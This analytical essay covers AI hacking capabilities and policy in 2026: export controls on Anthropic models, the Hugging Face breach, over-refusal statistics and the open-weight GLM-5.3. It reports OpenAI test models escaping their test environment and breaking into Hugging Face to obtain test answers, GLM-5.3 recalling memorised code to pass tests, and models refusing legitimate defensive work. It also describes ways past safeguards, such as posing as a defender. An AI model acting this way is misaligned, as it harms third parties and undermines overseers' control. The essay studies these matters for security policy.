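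Administration officials saw a more serious danger. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users of Fable 5 the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused (reported in Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

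Anthropic tested the researchers' examples on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The examples therefore gave an attacker nothing new. But flaws that weak models can find are a poor test of how well the same method would work on harder flaws, which was the government's concern. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), an official said the administration did not consider models below the level of Mythos a threat to national security. The officials quoted in these reports gave no example of the method producing a more dangerous result.

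Talks between Anthropic and several government agencies brought the models back in stages. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases and passed those requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It also promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

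Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that such filters slow defenders down while attackers turn to other models.

### Who gets to be a defender

By June 2026 about 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Smaller firms get some protection indirectly. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, a dentist's office that installs the update is safer, but Microsoft won't check the office's booking software or network settings. Moussouris pointed out that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, and that those most in need of help would have to use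 weaker models whenever a filter blocked their requests.

Anthropic responded in August by offering the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much harder if customers receive only a list of flaws or a suggested fix and cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic began using Mythos 5 for Claude Security scans, which large business customers can run on their own code, and started working with security companies to put the model in their products. This helps organisations that want their code checked, but it does less for independent researchers who need to examine someone else's software or demonstrate that an attack works.

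In October Anthropic also began accepting applications for Mythos 5.1 through its vetting programme for security professionals, with three levels of access. Applicants need a paid account, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), but no longer have to run infrastructure that millions of people depend on.

Volunteer maintainers have a different problem, because a better search tool can add to work they already cannot finish. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, pays in credits for using Claude. Credits can help with writing and testing fixes, but someone who knows the program still has to decide whether to accept each fix. OpenAI addressed the workload more directly in June with a project it runs with the security company Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the project's engineers review the findings before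 maintainers see them and help write the fixes.

Foreign defenders depend on the US government as well as the AI companies for access. Project Glasswing had just expanded to more than 15 countries when the order of June 12 cut off its foreign members. When some American organisations got Mythos 5 back two weeks later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. A hospital or power company abroad could lose its best defensive tool again through no fault of its own.

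The power to choose who gets access is also valuable to the AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with access can offer its customers something that an excluded competitor cannot. OpenAI's answer is published criteria and identity checks, although it still writes the criteria and judges the applications. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind.

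After June, the government also influenced who could use new models. One person familiar with the dispute over Fable 5 described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law that sets out a fair, transparent procedure based on technical evidence.

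## Why defenders need the knowledge attackers use, July 2026

About two weeks after Anthropic began restoring Fable 5, a security team at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, found that closed models would not help it respond to an ongoing break-in. The team completed its investigation with the open-weight GLM-5.2. The case shows that refusals can hinder defenders. A developer can fix this by turning refusals off for people it trusts, but that won't help if it has removed the knowledge from the model.

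### The Hugging Face investigation

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents carried out the whole attack, which began with a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. Over a weekend the agents collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal groups of computers. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered any public model.

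Hugging Face also used AI to detect the attack. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts linked several of them, which revealed the break-in. The staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. They needed a timeline, a list of the traces the intruder had left, and a list of the passwords and keys it had touched. They also had to separate real damage from decoys.

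Hugging Face's staff first sent the material to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The wording suggests that filters stopped the requests, though trained refusals may have played a part. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys inside the company.

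Hugging Face did not name the providers in its disclosure. A second post named only Anthropic, according to Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026).

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it applies for customers. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. The attackers were closed models running without their usual safeguards, while the defenders faced such safeguards at full strength. The case therefore provides little evidence about how criminals use open-weight models.

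### What the developers and their critics said

To address the problem, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme and urged other defenders to apply. Soni and Singh's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that when Reuters asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to its blog post and Anthropic did not immediately respond. The article also explains that developers hesitate to relax the safeguards because intruders in recent attacks had tricked models by posing as defenders. GLM-5.2 is easy to fool in this way. Axios found hackers reporting that they could get past its refusals by claiming to want to protect their company from the attack in question.

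Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His business depends on open models, and he opposed restricting them even before the attack. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued that American developers had no reason to block tasks that Chinese models handle freely.

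Sacks's marginal-risk argument is strong for the task Hugging Face needed done, which was interpreting an attack log. If anyone can have GLM-5.2 do this, blocking the same request on a closed model does not protect anyone. The argument is much weaker for building exploits. GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models at that task, so a closed model that helped everyone with exploits would give attackers help they could not get from an open-weight model.

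Hugging Face wrote that the incident was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training institute SANS, agrees that applying for an exception is no substitute for a tested model. Lee co-wrote an industry review of the incident, which Hugging Face's team checked. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, Mari DeGrazia, who teaches a course on using local models in investigations, adds that local models cost less to use on large volumes of data and don't limit the number of requests. She still recommends commercial models where they suit the job.

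This advice assumes that capable open-weight models remain available and still contain the relevant knowledge, but neither is certain. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Companies that shared Hugging Face's frustration soon organised. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 40 organisations promised to develop open security tools, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

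### What defensive work requires

Defenders use attack knowledge for different purposes, and some tasks need much more of it than others.

A responder who finds an unfamiliar program on a server must work out what it copies, where it sends the copies and how it survives a restart. People who write malicious code usually disguise all this, so the responder must know the common disguises. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a defender who asks how a "persistence mechanism" works, meaning the part of a program that keeps an intruder inside a system. Someone writing malicious code could ask the same question.

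Proving that a flaw is real comes closer to carrying out an attack, because the most convincing evidence is a short program that triggers the flaw. An attacker starts with the same kind of program, but usually has to go on to take control of the flawed software. A defender can often stop once the software crashes, since that may be enough to justify a repair. The defender needs to go further when the flaw's severity is in doubt, because a crash alone may not show how much damage an attacker could do.

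After a programmer writes a fix, somebody has to try the attack again, along with variations of it, since a fix may block one route to the flaw and leave another open. The dispute over Fable 5 in June was about this step.

To recognise an intrusion, defenders need to know how the parts of an attack fit together. According to SANS, the early probes at Hugging Face were each too weak to raise an alarm. Some detection software works without knowledge of attacks by learning what normal activity looks like and flagging whatever differs. But it can also flag a new program or an employee working at night, so someone still has to decide which alerts matter.

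Even defenders who know attacks well cannot always tell whether a file is malicious. The agents at Hugging Face had left scattered fragments of test code that responders could not distinguish from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, a defence that does not require identifying every file.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes using the same data to train an attack model and a defence model, both built from an open model with 80 billion weights. The data are records of attacks from automated tests against deliberately vulnerable software. From each confirmed flaw, the researchers derive attack inputs for the attack examples and information about detecting those inputs for the defence examples. They argue that internet text is a poor source for both because it rarely includes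 the failed attempts before a successful attack. Defenders see those failures in their logs, often before the attack succeeds.

### How often models refused real defenders

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often AI models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting deflections and uselessly vague advice as refusals.

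The refusal rate varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The rate varied even more by task. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to break into), 34.3% about analysing malicious software, 22.7% about assessing flaws and 18.9% about responding to incidents.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests, but the words alone did not explain the refusals. The researchers trained a program to predict refusals and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.57 when given only whether a request contained such words or a claim of authorisation, and 0.83 when given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning. The models seem to have reacted to any request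 that resembled a harmful one, so avoiding certain words will not always get a defender an answer.

Saying that the work was authorised made models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. This may be because people mention their role mainly when a request is sensitive, so the researchers also reworded refused requests to leave it out. The refusal rate for that group fell to 13.7%. Some of the fall may be due to chance, because a model that refuses a request once sometimes answers it on a second try. Even so, the result fits one explanation proposed by Campbell and colleagues, that models learn to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers make them too.

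They expect refusals to cause more trouble for AI agents that defend a network without supervision. A student can rephrase a question, while an agent may simply fail, perhaps without reporting it. Suppose an agent has to respond to an incident, analyse the malicious software and harden the system. If it met the refusal rates in the study and each refusal were independent, it would get through all three steps only about 30% of the time:

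(1 − 0.189) × (1 − 0.343) × (1 − 0.438) ≈ 0.30

The three models date from 2024, so these rates do not describe 2026 models. In the competition, the models refused no requests for log analysis, but 2026 safeguards blocked Hugging Face's logs, which were full of real exploit code. The difference may come from the content of the logs, newer filters, or both.

### Refusal, restriction and removal for different users

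Each approach to safety affects attackers, vetted defenders and unvetted defenders differently.

| Approach | Attackers | Vetted defenders | Unvetted defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters on a closed model | Must disguise their requests and risk a ban | Can work freely once the developer lifts the refusals | Lose help with some legitimate work |
| Refusals in an open-weight model | Can remove them | Can remove them | Can remove them or download an altered copy |
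| Restricted access to a closed model | Must deceive the developer or steal an account | Get the full ability | Get a weaker model or only its finished results |
| Knowledge removed from an open-weight model | Must supply the knowledge or train it back in | Have the same gap, unless they can also use a complete model | Have the same gap |

Vetting could have solved Hugging Face's main problem, but it had practical limits in July 2026. *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face*, by the security company PromptArmor, lists some of them. Anthropic's programme for security professionals covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and security teams still reported blocked requests on models with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic also recorded what customers sent to Fable 5 and allowed its staff to review it. A victim of a break-in may not want to give an outside company logs that contain customers' data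 and working passwords. Hugging Face had particular reason for caution because the attack came from a leading provider's models, though it could not have known this.

Developers can fix such problems without changing what a model knows. In September Anthropic introduced a system that monitors business customers for misuse without retaining their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Anthropic is also including Mythos 5 in security products that cover incident response, so a hospital that can afford one could get an analysis of an attack without being vetted itself.

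Developers can also adjust refusals quickly. Fable 5 switches to a less capable model for sensitive biology questions, and at first it also did this for many ordinary questions about symptoms and test results. An August update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer that had filtered the same material out of the training data would have had to train the model further or start again.

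The effect of removal also depends on what other developers do. If one developer leaves hacking knowledge out of its open-weight model, attackers and defenders can both download a different one. Removal makes a real difference only when all comparable open-weight models lack that knowledge. It would then favour vetted defenders, who would still have closed models, over attackers, who would have to restore the missing knowledge or trick their way into a closed service.

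Removing this knowledge from open-weight models would hurt unvetted defenders most, including volunteer maintainers, small companies, and foreign organisations that a government order can cut off. A well-funded criminal group might pay to train the knowledge back into a model, but a school with one IT technician could not. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". He was speaking of restrictions in general, but his objection applies to removal if attackers can reverse it more easily than small defenders can.

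### Does removal weaken detection?

The best-known evidence comes from research on toxic language. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained language models on differently filtered text and compared them. Removing toxic text from the training data made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognising it.

The finding is old and may not apply to hacking or biology, since filtering affected toxic language and scientific facts differently in other tests. Still, it suggests a model might learn to recognise something and to produce it from the same examples. If so, a developer could not use filtering to remove a model's ability to attack while keeping its ability to defend.

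Few studies have tested models' defensive skill after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning to check what their filtered models had kept. A model could pass these tests and still be unable to help a laboratory identify an unusual infection. The paired training in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reflects a belief that attack data improve defence. To test this, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with attack data and one without, and compare how well they detect intrusions.

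Protein models provide the closest thing to such a comparison. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models generally predict the effects of viral mutations better, but that most of this improvement is lost when the training data excludes viral proteins. They treated this as a reduction in dangerous ability, but public health laboratories could use the same ability to judge whether a new variant might escape a vaccine, so the reduction also measures a loss for defenders. The result does not show how much this loss would slow a real laboratory, which has other tools and can run experiments.

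The laboratory could also easily restore the ability itself, but so could an attacker. A filter that is easy to reverse barely hinders skilled defenders and offers little protection. If researchers make removal more durable, defenders will also find the knowledge harder to restore.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training, by alternating normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a suppressed model with 1 billion weights needed more than 20 times as much further training on such papers as a filtered model did. Stronger suppression also made the model lose some of the knowledge it was meant to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

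Glarou and Jaggi tested the method on medicine. If a developer suppressed knowledge of a real danger just as thoroughly but defined it too broadly, doctors and vaccine researchers would have much more trouble recovering what they needed. That risk is considerable, since the strict filter for *Deep Ignorance* also caught a lot of ordinary text.

Defenders may not always need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can answer questions using documents they give it. A vaccine laboratory, for example, has a library of papers and time to choose among them. A security team can prepare reports on past attacks, but not on a method nobody has seen before. Interpreting such a method takes skill in reasoning about code, which documents do not supply.

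### Why biology differs from cyber security

Defending against disease also draws on knowledge that an attacker would want, so a poorly targeted filter could impair that work. Vaccine developers need to know which parts of a virus the immune system can recognise and how mutations change them. Designers of diagnostic tests need to know which genetic sequences distinguish a virus from its relatives and which mutations could make a test fail. Scientists who monitor outbreaks look for changes that might help a virus spread or resist drugs.

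However, these tasks have less in common with an attack than the corresponding tasks in cyber security. A programmer who wants to prove that a flaw is real normally has to trigger it, and can do so harmlessly on an isolated computer. Vaccine developers can usually work with a harmless part of a virus. They seldom need instructions for producing a dangerous virus in quantity or releasing it, so an AI developer could leave those instructions out of a model with little harm to medicine. Some work on dangerous viruses is necessary, but relatively few laboratories do it.

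Those laboratories are also easier to identify than software defenders. Most work on the most dangerous pathogens happens in institutions that already control who may handle them, and an AI developer can ask for proof of employment there. A useful security researcher may be a student or an unpaid maintainer with no institution. There are many doctors, but most need general medical knowledge, which a well-targeted filter would keep. The questions about symptoms and test results that Fable 5 used to pass to a weaker model were mostly of this general kind.

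Vetting would still leave gaps. New outbreaks can begin in places with few well-known laboratories, and a clinic there might need specialist help quickly. A foreign laboratory could also lose access to a closed model overnight, as the foreign members of Project Glasswing did in June.

Remedies take longer in biology than in software, which favours stricter limits in biology. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December, which was a record. Making enough doses and giving them to people took longer still. A head start of a few months would therefore help defenders much less in biology than it does in software.

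Because remedies are slow, speeding them up is also valuable. An AI model that shortened the development of a vaccine by a month might save many lives, and removing virology from every model as a precaution would give up that chance. A better arrangement would leave the most dangerous knowledge out of models that anyone can download and give vetted laboratories a complete version. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested might allow this, if the public version could resist a determined attacker.

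### Where removal costs defenders little and where it costs much

Removing knowledge from a model harms defenders least when the knowledge is narrow, few of them need it, and those few can get it elsewhere. Detailed instructions for producing and releasing a pathogen meet these conditions fairly well. Knowledge of how viruses change meets them less well because surveillance laboratories around the world use it, although many of these laboratories can be identified and have the documents and data to make up for what a model lacks.

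Filtering training data does much more harm in cyber security. Removing texts about hacking would leave a model's general programming skill intact but might still deprive defenders of help with reading malicious code or recognising an attack. Most of the people and organisations that need this help have not been vetted.

The most plausible candidate for removal in this field is the ability to turn a flaw into a complete, reliable attack. Penetration testers and some researchers need it, but many other defenders can manage with a simple demonstration that the flaw exists. In mid-2026, open-weight models were already much worse at building such attacks than at finding flaws. To keep them worse at it by removing knowledge, a developer would need a model that can interpret an exploit but cannot write one. Hugging Face's responders needed to interpret exploits, and the old result on toxic language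 gives some reason to doubt that filtering can remove one ability and keep the other.

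## GLM-5.3 is published and the forecasts are tested, August to November 2026

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that found software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It also more than doubled the score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at turning flaws into working attacks, a skill in which open-weight models had been far behind. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks and then published them. The release began to test predictions that several people had made in April about what would happen once criminals could get a model like Mythos Preview.

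### Z.ai's announcement and the two-week delay

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments to improve at finding flaws. Its ability to build exploits improved more than the company had planned, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as this training increased.

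Z.ai published these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws in source code (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Building exploits for 41 browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| The same tasks with six hours allowed | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Baptista and Chen of Reuters pointed out that GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. But Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld in April. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, close to GLM-5.3's 54.4% in Z.ai's. CAISI and Z.ai used different set-ups, so a difference of less than three points means little.

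During the delay, Z.ai ran security checks and worked on the model's safeguards. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through the company's service, but KrASIA reports that Z.ai limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users. Researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities tested the model, as did Chinese security companies including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia AI works with Z.ai on risk management, so it is not an independent source.

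Z.ai described three protections: a system that screened requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. Z.ai planned from the start to lift its access restrictions after two weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no end date for theirs.

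### The open shield and OpenAI's reply

Z.ai presented the release as a service to defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. "It must also have an open shield." Companies and governments depend on many open-source programs, whose code attackers can already read. Z.ai argued that the people who maintain this code should have an equally open tool for checking it. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, who would not need the hardware to run such a large model themselves.

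Z.ai reported that its models had found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists flaws in Android, Windows and macOS, and Axios also mentions the Linux kernel. The severity of the flaws is less clear, because Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high, while the other article describes a similar number as medium to high.

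These verified flaws are better evidence of usefulness to defenders than the CyberGym score. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) warns that CyberGym does not measure the ability to discover new flaws. When CyberGym's inventors looked for new flaws, they got 759 crashes, but after people checked them, only nine proved to be previously unknown flaws. A model can therefore score well and still give a maintainer a long list of crashes to sort through.

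Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July had already supported Z.ai's case. A foreign hospital or a volunteer maintainer without access to Mythos could use GLM-5.3 in the same way.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on August 17, linking to Z.ai's announcement and warning that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and its own test agents had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier, though neither fact makes the warning wrong. The acceleration Brockman predicted was milder than what some people had predicted in April, and even defenders of open weights came to accept it.

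### A head start of about 143 days

Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing on April 7. Two weeks from Z.ai's announcement was August 28. The number of days between these dates, month by month from April to August, is:

23 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 28 = 143

The weights may have come out slightly later than planned. Nathan Lambert of Ai2 wrote on October 6 that they had been public for more than a month, so they were out by September 6 at the latest. A September 6 release would make the head start 152 days. With either date, it lasted just under five months, near the lower end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months.

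Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published one about three months later. Because the forecast was about many companies, one early release does not prove it right or wrong, but it does show that defenders could not count on having six months.

A rival closed model had arrived much sooner. On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI could still filter requests to GPT-5.5 and ban its users, but with GLM-5.3, attackers could get comparable skill at exploits and no one could monitor or stop them.

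Few organisations had the full 143 days. Those that joined Project Glasswing on June 2 had 87 days before the weights were due. The government's order of June 12 then cut off access to the Mythos models for at least two weeks, leaving at most 73 days. Foreign members lost more time because their access took longer to restore.

Defenders also needed time to fix each flaw and get the fix installed. If a fix took two weeks, Anthropic's average, and installation took the usual 45 days, a maintainer had to receive a report by June 30 for users to be reasonably safe by August 28. Most reports did not lead to a fix within two weeks, and maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported open-source flaws by November.

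### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its own assessment on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

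If both models made 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were also independent, two equally good models would differ by ten or more successes about a third of the time by chance, so a difference of six is no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at this task.

In the spring, no other model had come close to Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws. When Anthropic tested its models on flaws from an older version of Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic also reported that on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran its own code on the target for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so without special tools.

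Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, and said defenders could benefit too. The failure of the safeguards mainly helps people with little skill, since a capable group could have removed the refusals from the published weights anyway.

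Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with cheaper open-weight ones, so it benefits if customers and governments regard open-weight models as dangerous. It had also justified Project Glasswing by predicting that others would soon have this ability. But in the assessment Anthropic also admits that a cheaper rival had caught up with a model it had presented as exceptional, which does not help it sell its own models. CAISI, which sells no models, reached a similar judgement, although it belongs to a government that sees China as a competitor in AI.

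Two further evaluations support the finding of a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular tested the published weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, and that Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better.

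In the three attacks it completed, the model moved from one computer to others on the network and repaired its own tools when they failed. It still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular first saw similar progress in a closed model, GPT-5.2, in December 2025, about eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. This fits the earlier evidence that open-weight models are further behind in long attacks than in single tasks. Defenders may therefore have had a longer head start against attacks on whole networks than against individual exploits.

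Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that the researchers examined, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed parts of the original code from memory. A model that has memorized the original code may find a planted flaw by noticing the change, but that would not help it find a flaw that was there from the beginning, which is what a real attacker or defender usually needs. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects comparisons between developers less than it affects estimates of what any model can do outside the laboratory.

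### Six Firefox releases

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap in current software. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so anyone can read a security fix before the version containing it comes out. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out and asked it to attack that version.

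GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

The $1,000 does not include preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on their Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to do some of this work, but would not have to repeat all of it for every new version. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and their result suggests that the model can replace much of the expertise such a hacker lacks. It is less clear whether a beginner could have built the test environment.

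The six successes were also not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with an unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. This should make similar attacks harder, so the success rate against the six earlier versions may not apply to later ones.

Mozilla had already used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but GLM-5.3, a cheaper model, still compromised the browser a few months later. The earlier fixes probably made Firefox safer, though nobody knows how many more exploitable flaws GLM-5.3 would have found without them. But each later fix gave attackers new information, and removing older flaws does not prevent that.

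The same approach failed against Google Chrome, where the researchers also spent about $100,000 on computing. They don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable model might succeed. But it does show that the Firefox result can't be assumed to apply to other browsers.

No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's own. Epoch AI had described the work as a security exercise, but its actions otherwise looked like a real attacker's. The finding casts doubt on the usefulness of the two-week delay, during which Z.ai had promised to strengthen its safeguards.

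Firefox and Chrome release updates every week. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could use it for about five days before the next update, and for longer against people who update late. Ament and colleagues recommend shortening the patch gap, but do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### What came to light in October

In October, an unusual number of serious flaws became public, and some people began calling the month "Black October". The most important were two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Its developers released emergency fixes on October 21. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). These models were closed, so the case does not show open weights helping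 attackers or defenders find a flaw.

Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act faster than website operators. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no large-scale exploitation.

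The attacks on the decoys prove that somebody had a working exploit within days, but not whether that person used an AI model, or which one. Epoch AI's study makes it plausible that an open-weight model could have helped, although experienced attackers have long been able to work backwards from a fix to an exploit without AI.

A serious flaw in GitLab, software that programmers use to store and manage code, also became public that month. In late October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert mentioned the Binance case but doubted it was a good indicator of new harm from AI, since cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years.

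A rise in disclosed flaws is hard to interpret because each disclosure helps users protect themselves but also helps attackers find weaknesses. Software can end up safer or more exposed, depending on how quickly users get the fixes.

### Attacks with open-weight models

There is little evidence that attackers have used open-weight models in real break-ins. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack happened before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public. An agent consists of a model and the software that lets it act, and either part can be open source. Axios did not identify the model in its description of the attack, so the attack is at most weak evidence about open weights.

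By October 6, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco, who cites Lambert. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of the model in one month, though such counts include repeated and automated downloads.

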